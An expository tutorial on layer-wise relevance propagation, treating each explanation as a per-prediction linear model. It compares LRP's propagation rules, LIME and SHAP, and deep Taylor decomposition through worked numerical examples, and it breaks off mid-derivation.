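# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a linear model of each prediction

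## Explaining one prediction with a linear model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from one output score, such as the score for the label "dog" on a photograph, and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share. An input's share, called its relevance, is positive if it counts towards the score and negative if it counts against it. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and researchers have since applied it to images, text and human gait. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise 57 people by their gait and used LRP to find which moments of the stride each identification depended on.

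We can read the relevances as the terms of a linear model that replaces the network for that one input. We therefore start with linear models, because dividing their scores into shares needs no special method.

### Weights and contributions

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the classifier learned for it, and $b$ is a constant called the bias. In the simplest case, the classifier picks one class if the score is above zero and the other if it is below.

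The weight $w_i$ is how much the score would change if $x_i$ rose by one. The contribution $w_i x_i$ is how much input $i$ added to this score. The two are easy to confuse, but they can rank the inputs differently.

Take a classifier that separates complaints from a company's other mail. Its inputs are word counts, a representation called a "bag of words" because it discards word order. Suppose the bias is −0.5 and one message contains "late" four times and "refund" and "thanks" once each.

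| Word | Weight | Count in this message | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| fraud | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| late | 1.2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| thanks | −2.0 | 1 | −2.0 |

The contributions and the bias sum to 5.3, so the classifier files the message as a complaint. "Refund" has the largest weight, but "late" contributed most. "Fraud" has a large weight but contributed nothing because it does not occur in the message. The weight of "refund" shows how much one more occurrence would change the score, but explaining where the 5.3 came from requires the contributions.

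Now suppose the classifier records only whether a word occurs, as 1 or 0. "Late" then has the value 1 and contributes 1.2, which is its weight. Every word that is present contributes its weight, because $w_i \times 1 = w_i$, and every absent word contributes zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with a toy model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment returns far more per unit, so any spare money should go there. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 of the final 115,000. According to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022),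 a sensitivity such as a weight has units of output per unit of input, whereas a contribution has the same units as the output. This is why contributions can add up to a score and weights in general cannot.

The literature has no settled names for the weight and the contribution. Ancona and colleagues call the weight a "local" attribution and the contribution a "global" one, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses these labels. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, call them sensitivity and attribution. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and derived reference values for both quantities from the equations. They concluded that the two families of methods measure different things, so neither is a poor approximation of the other.

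Either ranking can mislead on real text. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) describes a linear classifier with a vocabulary of 70,631 words that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics with 80.1% accuracy. Its inputs were tf-idf values, which multiply a word's frequency in the document by a factor that grows with the word's rarity in the whole collection. In a ranking of words by contribution to the medical topic, the pronoun "she" came twentieth because one post contains it 18 times. For rankings by weight, *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (Horn, Arras and colleagues, 2017) warns of the opposite problem, that a classifier may put large weights on words that identify a class clearly but occur in very few of its documents.

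The bias does not belong to any input, so we need a convention for assigning it. Horst and colleagues give it its own share. Arras and colleagues divide it equally among the words that occur in the document. In the complaint example, this would subtract about 0.17 from the contribution of each of the three words present.

### Why a network has no single set of weights

Each layer of a neural network computes several weighted sums of the numbers it receives. The network applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum before passing it to the next layer. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the network would be equivalent to a single linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

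The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. LRP usually starts from the logits, as in the work of Arras and colleagues and of Horst and colleagues. The explained score is the number that LRP divides up, which can be a single logit or the difference between two.

Before a network can process text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. One of the networks that Arras and colleagues studied uses 300 numbers per word and takes up to 400 words of a document, so its input can contain up to 120,000 numbers. A reader can't interpret any of these numbers on its own, so an explanation in terms of words has to combine the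 numbers for each word.

In a linear classifier, each weight gives the effect of one input on the output. A neural network often has millions of weights, but they connect neighbouring layers, so an input's effect on the output depends on everything in between. Ancona and colleagues write this effect as a sum over all paths from the input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its connection weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. Training fixes the connection weights, but the slopes vary with the input, because a ReLU has slope 1 when it receives a positive number and slope 0 when it receives a negative one.

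A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see the consequence:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad f = h_1 + 3h_2$$

For the input (3, 1), the second ReLU returns zero and the network computes $2x_1 - x_2$, which is 5, with effective weights 2 and −1. For the input (1, 3), the first ReLU returns zero and the network computes $3x_2 - 3x_1$, which is 6, with effective weights −3 and 3. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the score in the first case and lowers it in the second. Averaging the two sets of weights gives −0.5 and 1, which are wrong for both inputs.

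### A new linear model for each prediction

The way out is to give up on one linear model for the whole network and to make a new one for every prediction. Such a model is a local linear surrogate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify it by noting that a simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a deep network is too hard to understand to serve as one. It needs a simpler "explanation model" beside it. Their definition of an additive explanation model is

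$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The variable $z_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ keeps its actual value and 0 when it is absent. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the credit that feature $i$ receives, and $\phi_0$ is what the model predicts when every feature is absent. A separate rule translates each pattern of ones and zeros back into an input for the original model. For a bag of words, 1 restores a word's count and 0 sets it to zero. Lundberg and Lee also say that such a model should have local accuracy, which means that $g$ must return the original model's score when every feature is present.

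For the complaint message the additive model is

$$g(z) = -0.5 + 3.0\,z_{\text{refund}} + 4.8\,z_{\text{late}} - 2.0\,z_{\text{thanks}}$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the contributions from the table. A word's contribution in the original model, whose variables are counts, is its weight in $g$, whose variables are presence and absence. If someone deletes all four occurrences of "late", both $g$ and the classifier return 0.5. Because the classifier is linear, the two agree for every combination of deletions.

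With a nonlinear model, that agreement is no longer guaranteed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). If absent features are set to zero, the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases. An additive model that is right in those three cases must have $\phi_0 = \phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0$, so it predicts 0 in the fourth case, where the true output is 1. Giving each feature a coefficient of one half matches the cases where both are present or both absent, but it predicts 0.5 when only one is missing, where the true output is 0. Every additive surrogate for this function is wrong in at least one case, and which cases it gets wrong depends on the method.

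They also differ in how they represent an "absent" input. Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients, a common method, assigns the two features one half each when the point of comparison is (0, 0), and 0 and 1 when it is (1, 0). Even a linear model has this ambiguity. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, compares each input with its average. For independent inputs, the coefficient then becomes $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$. If the average message contained "late" once, the word would receive 3.6 in the example instead of 4.8.

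### LIME: fitting the surrogate by regression

The standard way to obtain such a surrogate is to fit it to the model's behaviour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which takes this approach. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count it among 26 methods that work by simulating feature removal.

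For a text, LIME makes many damaged copies of the document. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe, it draws at random how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of them. The default is 5,000 copies. LIME runs the model on each copy and then looks for the linear function $g$ of word presence that minimises

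$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output on a copy and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy departs further from the original. This is ordinary weighted regression, apart from a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. The coefficients are the explanation, and usually the user sees only the largest. LIME never looks inside the model, so it works for any model that one can query.

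Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation attributed the prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

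LIME's coefficients are closer to contributions than to weights. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear model on tf-idf inputs, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product of the word's weight and its tf-idf value. The factor arises because the program rescales each document's values to a fixed overall length, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. The derivation assumes that all of LIME's altered copies of the document count equally, but experiments with the default settings agreed with it closely.

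The fit depends on choices that have little to do with the model. One is the bandwidth, which controls how fast $\pi(z)$ shrinks. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and in one of their examples the coefficient of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as the bandwidth grew. Random sampling adds uncertainty too, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates. Another choice is what to fit. LIME fits class probabilities, although a linear function can return any real number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers logits a more natural target, though the coefficients then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the final decision.

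Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the error of the fit on the sampled copies gives some warning of this. LIME also has to run the model on every copy. In 2016 it took under three seconds to explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

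LRP computes its coefficients by running the network forward once on the unaltered input and then making one backward pass, in which fixed rules divide the explained score among the units of each layer in turn. It therefore needs no sampling, neighbourhood or regression. Horst and colleagues show that on a single linear layer the result is the plain contribution, $w_i x_i$. According to Ancona and colleagues, the disadvantage of all methods based on a backward pass is that their scores are hard to relate directly to a change in the output. LIME, by contrast, fits its coefficients to outputs measured after parts of the input are deleted.

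## How relevance is passed backwards through a network

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by a set of constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP. The literature therefore contains many rules for the backward pass, and they can give different relevances for the same prediction.

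### Messages and conservation

The output neuron's relevance is the explained score $f(x)$. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it. The part that goes from neuron $j$ down to neuron $i$ is called a message, written $R_{i \leftarrow j}$. Messages have to satisfy two equations:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j$$

The first equation defines a neuron's relevance as the sum of the messages that reach it from the layer above. The second requires each neuron to pass on exactly what it received. If we add up the second equation over all neurons of a layer, we find that the layer below has the same total. This holds for every pair of layers, so

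$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

where the number in brackets is the layer and layer 1 is the input. This property is called conservation.

These equations do not require a neural network. Bach and colleagues also applied them to an older kind of image classifier, which compares small patches of the picture with a vocabulary of typical patches. The last step of the backward pass divides each patch's relevance equally among its pixels, because the classifier has no further structure to guide the division.

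Conservation is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. Take a linear classifier and divide its score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution:

$$R_i = f(x)\,\frac{|w_i x_i|}{\sum_{i'} |w_{i'} x_{i'}|}$$

In the complaint example, "refund", "late" and "thanks" contributed 3.0, 4.8 and −2.0, and the score was 5.3. The formula gives the three words relevances of 1.62, 2.60 and 1.08. These add up to 5.3, so relevance is conserved, but "thanks" now counts as evidence for a complaint although it lowered the score by 2. The formula gives every input's relevance the same sign as the score. Bach and colleagues prefer to give each input its contribution plus an equal share of the bias, which also conserves relevance and allows the signs to differ.

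Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a rule could give every pixel the same relevance, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still conserve relevance for every image. Neither scheme depends on what the network computed, so a useful rule must also draw on the forward pass. Bach and colleagues suggest an optional condition of this kind, which is that if a neuron and the sum of its inputs are both positive, an input that contributed more should not receive less relevance.

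### The basic rule

In the forward pass, neuron $j$ receives the activation $a_i$ of each neuron $i$ in the layer below, multiplied by the weight $w_{ij}$ of their connection. It adds these contributions and its bias $b_j$, and then applies its activation function $g$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j)$$

In the first layer the activations $a_i$ are the inputs $x_i$. Suppose for now that there are no biases. The simplest way to use the forward pass is to make the messages from neuron $j$ proportional to the contributions it received, so that $R_{i \leftarrow j} = k_j\, a_i w_{ij}$ for some number $k_j$. The messages must add up to $R_j$, and the contributions add up to $z_j$, so $k_j$ has to be $R_j / z_j$. Adding up the messages that reach neuron $i$ then gives the basic rule:

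$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Later papers call this rule LRP-0 or the z-rule. A neuron whose activation $a_i$ is zero receives no relevance, because $a_i$ appears as a factor, and passes none on. An input whose contribution has the opposite sign to $z_j$ receives a message with the opposite sign to $R_j$.

A small network shows the rule at work:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad f = 3h_1 + h_2$$

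At the input (2, 1), the first hidden neuron adds 2 and −1 and returns 1. The second adds −2 and 3 and also returns 1. The output is $3 + 1 = 4$, so the backward pass starts with a relevance of 4.

| Message | Contribution in the forward pass | Sum at the upper neuron | Relevance of the upper neuron | Message under the basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ to $h_1$ | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| $f$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
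| $h_1$ to $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| $h_1$ to $x_2$ | −1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| $h_2$ to $x_1$ | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $h_2$ to $x_2$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The relevance of $x_1$ is $6 - 2 = 4$ and that of $x_2$ is $-3 + 3 = 0$. The total is 4 in every layer. $x_2$ has zero relevance even though it contributes to both hidden neurons, because the two messages it receives from them cancel.

The message from $h_1$ to $x_1$ is larger than the whole explained score. This happens when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because their sum $z_j$ is then small compared with the individual contributions. A neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 and a relevance of 1 passes on 100 and −99. For a given $R_j$, the messages grow without limit as $z_j$ approaches zero, and the rule is undefined at zero. Most of the other rules for linear layers deal with this problem.

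### Rules for contributions that cancel

**The epsilon rule** adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Here the sign of zero counts as positive. The messages from neuron $j$ are those of the basic rule multiplied by $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a neuron whose sum is 10 loses about 1% of its relevance, while one whose sum is 0.1 loses half. Neurons therefore lose the largest share of their relevance when their inputs are weak or largely cancel out. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes the result of a large $\varepsilon$ as a sparser, less noisy explanation in which only the most salient factors remain.

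Bach and colleagues compared $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with $\varepsilon = 100$ on a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The larger value gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. They suggested that neurons with small sums produce many of the negative messages, so damping those neurons removes negative relevance first. They checked this explanation on only a few images.

The epsilon rule breaks conservation because the relevance it removes is not passed to any other neuron. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which is far too large for such a small network, the relevances in the worked example shrink to (1.6, 0), and 60% of the score disappears. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) therefore treats LRP scores as an approximation of the output, not an exact decomposition. Bach and colleagues used no stabiliser for their heatmaps of handwritten digits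 because relevance leaked away with one, particularly when they explained the score of a class other than the digit's own.

**The alpha-beta rule** treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and let $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ be its positive and negative parts, so that one of them is always zero. In the form that Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use, the rule is

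$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Bach and colleagues originally wrote a plus sign before $\beta$ and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ is the same as the later setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The terms in each denominator have the same sign and cannot cancel, so no message can be larger than $\alpha$ times the relevance of the neuron it comes from. The two parameters also let the user decide how much negative evidence to show.

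That control is also a weakness, because the user, rather than the network, sets the balance between positive and negative messages. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, every neuron that has inputs of both signs and a relevance of 1 passes 2 to its positive contributors and −1 to its negative ones. A neuron with contributions of 100 and −1 therefore sends the same messages as one with contributions of 100 and −99. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is zero divided by zero, and setting it to zero doubles the relevance. This would happen at the output in the worked example, where both contributions are positive, so the basic rule is the sensible choice there. Applying $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ to the hidden neurons then gives messages of 6 and −3 from $h_1$ and of −1 and 2 from $h_2$, which add up to input relevances of (5, −1).

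Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ discards negative contributions. The output neuron again sends 3 to $h_1$ and 1 to $h_2$. Only $x_1$ contributed positively to $h_1$ and only $x_2$ contributed positively to $h_2$, so $x_1$ receives all 3 from $h_1$ and $x_2$ receives the 1 from $h_2$, giving relevances of (3, 1). This alpha-1-beta-0 rule has no parameter to tune, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes it as a common default for images.

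If the explained score is positive, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule cannot show evidence against it. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, recall a 2020 finding that the heatmaps of some LRP rules hardly change when one randomises the last layer or explains a different class. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule has this problem in deep networks because each step of the backward pass multiplies the relevances by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns any relevances from the upper layers into a multiple of the same pattern. The upper layers can then change only the overall strength of the heatmap, and this difference disappears when the heatmap is scaled for display.

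**The gamma rule** lies between these extremes. It increases the positive weights by a factor that the user chooses:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j, \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is the basic rule when $\gamma = 0$, and it approaches the alpha-1-beta-0 rule as $\gamma$ grows, if the activations are not negative. In the worked example with $\gamma = 1$, the contributions to $h_1$ become 4 and −1, and those to $h_2$ become −2 and 6. The messages are then 4 and −1 from $h_1$, and −0.5 and 1.5 from $h_2$. They add up to relevances of (3.5, 0.5), halfway between the results of the two other rules.

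The rule thus weakens negative evidence without removing it, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, calls a preference for positive contributions. The rule also limits the size of messages. For an active ReLU neuron with no bias and no negative inputs, the positive messages add up to less than $(1 + \gamma)/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance. This factor is 2 for $\gamma = 1$ and 5 for $\gamma = 0.25$, the default in the software that Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* documents. If inputs can be negative, the rule no longer serves its purpose, because it also enlarges the negative contributions that come from positive weights on negative inputs.

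The rules give these results for the same network and the same input:

| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ (basic rule at the output) | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Four of the five conserve relevance, but depending on the rule, $x_2$ counts for the score, against it or not at all. Researchers therefore need reasons beyond conservation to choose a rule, and in practice they have mostly relied on experience with a type of data. For text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports good results with the epsilon rule and a small $\varepsilon$. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) still uses that rule for the linear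 layers of language models. For images, researchers often use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues conclude that no single rule suits all models and datasets.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main defect of the modified rules is that users have to adjust the parameters or the mixture to each dataset. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls the parameters "interpretability-hyperparameters", which the user sets or optimises. There is usually no known correct explanation to optimise against, so a user who tunes until the heatmap looks right may end up with one that reflects their own expectations.

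Mixing rules solves some problems. Sixt and Landgraf discuss a mixture that applies the alpha-1-beta-0 rule to the convolutional layers of an image network, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch, and the basic rule to the fully connected layers above them. Its heatmaps change with the explained class, but according to Sixt and Landgraf they remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. If the last of these layers outputs 8 by 8 positions, the layers above it can only brighten or darken the cells of an 8-by-8 grid laid over a fixed pattern.

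Another approach changes the network instead of the rule. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites a trained network as a pair of networks with only non-negative weights. It then explains them using $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, because there are no negative weights whose influence a larger $\gamma$ would reduce.

### Activation functions and pooling

The rules so far divide a neuron's relevance among the contributions to its sum $z_j$. The relevance, however, belongs to the neuron's output $a_j = g(z_j)$, so the backward pass first has to cross the activation function. LRP does this with the identity rule, which leaves the relevance unchanged:

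$$R(z_j) = R(a_j)$$

Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged because the function has only one input, so there is nothing to divide. As Bach and colleagues point out, the function still affects the result indirectly, because it determines the neuron's output $a_j$ and thus how much relevance the neuron receives from above. The rule needs no derivative, so it also works for functions with jumps or corners. In their experiments, networks with ReLUs and networks with the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent produced similar heatmaps of handwritten digits.

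Bach and colleagues justify using the contributions to $z_j$ for functions that always increase and that return zero for zero, as both of these do. A function such as the logistic sigmoid returns 0.5 for zero, so a neuron can have relevance even though its inputs contributed nothing, and the basic rule would then divide by zero. The identity rule also passes on all of a neuron's relevance when the neuron is saturated. For example, the hyperbolic tangent of 3 is 0.995, and its slope there is about 0.01, so a small change in the neuron's inputs has almost no effect on its output. Passing on all the relevance is defensible if relevance is meant to account for the output's present value, but it makes the scores a poor guide to the effect of small changes.

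Image networks also contain pooling layers, which summarise a group of neighbouring activations in one number. Sum and average pooling are linear, so the basic rule applies. Max pooling returns the largest activation, and LRP usually treats it with a winner-take-all rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} R_j & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the largest activation in the group} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

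Bach and colleagues derive the rule for a maximum, which gives all the relevance to the largest input, as the limit of a family of averages. The family has a parameter $p$, where $p = 1$ is the ordinary mean and the average approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Input $i$ receives the share $a_i^p / \sum_{i'} a_{i'}^p$ of the relevance. If the activations are 2 and 1, the first receives two thirds for $p = 1$, four fifths for $p = 2$ and more than 99.9% for $p = 10$.

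Winner-take-all matches the forward pass, where only the largest activation affected the output, but it handles near ties badly. If the activations are 2.0 and 1.9, the first receives all the relevance, although the output would fall by only 0.1 without it. Montavon and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to the activations, even for max pooling, which would give the two neurons 51% and 49%. This assigns relevance to a neuron that had no influence on the output, but it prevents a tiny change in the image from moving all the relevance from one neuron to another.

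Layers that only rearrange numbers pass relevance back unchanged. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have attention and normalisation layers that multiply or divide activations by one another, so these layers need further rules.

### What happens to the biases

With biases, the contributions of the inputs no longer add up to $z_j$. Under the basic rule, the messages from neuron $j$ then add up to

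$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

The fraction $b_j / z_j$ of the relevance stays with the bias. In the complaint example, the bias is −0.5 and the score is 5.3, so the words receive $5.3 + 0.5 = 5.8$. When the bias has the same sign as the sum, the inputs receive less relevance than the neuron had. This happens at every neuron with a bias, so in a deep network the sum of the input relevances can be quite different from the explained score.

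As in a linear classifier, one can assign part of the score to the biases, so that the input relevances account only for the rest. Arras, Puri and colleagues do this, and they note that the token relevances add up exactly to the explained logit only if all biases are zero. They use this fact to check software. After every bias is set to zero, a correct program should return relevances that add up to the new logit.

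Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share of the relevance to be redistributed among the neuron's inputs, which restores the total. However, dividing that share equally gives relevance even to an input of zero.

The other rules need their own conventions for biases. The original alpha-beta rule adds positive biases to the positive contributions in the denominator and negative biases to the negative ones. Julia-XAI's version of the gamma rule increases positive biases by the same factor as positive weights. Montavon and colleagues add only positive biases to the denominator, and treat them as neurons that can hold relevance. Two implementations of the gamma rule can therefore return different numbers for the same network.

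### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether there was an analytical reason to make messages proportional to contributions. Montavon and colleagues offered one later in 2015 with deep Taylor decomposition, which derives some of the rules from a standard tool of calculus. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function around a chosen point by its value and its slopes at that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point $\tilde{x}$, which is then called a root point, the expansion is

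$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. The root point stands for a neutral input, similar to the real one but without the thing that the network detected. For a photograph of a building, Montavon and colleagues imagine the same photograph with the building blurred.

For a whole deep network, searching for a good root point is slow and may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time. In the worked example, the relevance of $h_1$ is

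$$R_{h_1} = 3\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

Its slopes are 3 and −3 where the neuron is active, and it reaches zero wherever $x_1 = x_2$. Each choice of root point on that line leads to a different rule:

| Root point | How to reach it from (2, 1) | Messages to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | set both inputs to zero | 6 and −3 | basic |
| (1, 1) | lower only the input that contributed positively | 3 and 0 | alpha-1-beta-0 |
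| (1.5, 1.5) | go to the nearest root point | 1.5 and 1.5 | $w^2$ |

For the second row, the difference between the input and the root point is (1, 0), and multiplying by the slopes gives 3 and 0. In this literature, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule for non-negative inputs is called the $z^+$ rule. The $w^2$ rule, which is new here, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, whatever the inputs are.

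Montavon and colleagues choose a root point based on which input values are possible. If an input can be any number, they take the nearest root point and obtain the $w^2$ rule. Activations after a ReLU layer cannot be negative, so the nearest root point may be impossible, and they use the $z^+$ rule instead. For pixels, which have a lowest and a highest value, they derive a third rule, $z^{\mathcal{B}}$. They prove that all three rules conserve relevance and never make it negative in a network with one hidden layer, as long as no bias is positive.

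In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, so the theory needs the additional assumption that $R_j = c_j a_j$, where $c_j$ is positive and stays constant while the expansion moves to the root point. The assumption holds exactly for $h_1$ in the worked example, where $c_j = 3$. Samek and colleagues argue that it holds approximately for lower layers, because any one activation enters $c_j$ only through two nested sums, which dilute its influence.

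Montavon and colleagues trained a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network at once lost relevance, while expanding it layer by layer conserved all of it. They then explained two large image networks without retraining them, using $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ for the first layer and $z^+$ for the rest. The heatmaps covered whole objects, such as both frogs in a picture of two. But the rules conserve relevance by construction, so the first result does not show whether the relevance reached the right pixels, and the second relies on visual inspection.

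Sixt and Landgraf reject the theory as a foundation for LRP. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and they prove that a valid root point must lie in the same region as the input. The usual rules do nothing to ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 inputs to a small network with random weights. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which they must have to lie in the same region. None of the four rules they tried reached 100%. They did not train the network, reasoning that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

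Their second objection concerns the choice of root points. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer expansion gives the same result as multiplying the gradient of the whole network by the distance from the root point, so the elaborate procedure adds nothing. If the root points may move with the input, the theory restricts them so little that it can justify any explanation. Requiring them to lie within the range of possible inputs does not settle the choice, because many root points do. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016) had already proposed a different criterion, a model of which part of the input is signal and which is noise, and it leads to other rules.

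Deep Taylor decomposition makes the assumption behind a rule visible. The basic rule compares the value of the neuron $h_1$ at the actual input with its value at an input where everything is zero, and the $z^+$ rule compares it with its value at an input where only the supporting evidence is weaker. The calculus does not determine which comparison is appropriate, because that depends on what the user wants to know.

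## The linear model that the backward pass produces

In the basic, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, every message to neuron $i$ contains that neuron's activation $a_i$ as a factor. Taking the factor out of the sum over the layer above gives

$$R_i = a_i\,\rho_i$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls $\rho_i$ the propagation coefficient. In the input layer, $a_i$ is the input $x_i$, so $R_i = x_i\rho_i$. This has the same form as the contribution $w_i x_i$ in a linear classifier, with $\rho_i$ in place of the weight. Unlike a weight, $\rho_i$ applies to only one prediction, because it depends on the activations of the forward pass.

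A few rules do not factor in this way. The $w^2$ rule distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone, so an input of zero can receive nonzero relevance, which cannot be written as a coefficient times the input.

### The basic rule as gradient times input

For the basic rule, the coefficient is $\rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j / z_j$. The relevance of the upper neuron is itself a product, $R_j = a_j\rho_j$, and its activation is $a_j = g(z_j)$. Substituting both gives a formula that contains only coefficients:

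$$\rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\,\rho_j$$

The recursion starts at the output, whose relevance is the score itself, so its coefficient is 1. Now compare the chain rule, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to each activation:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,g'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

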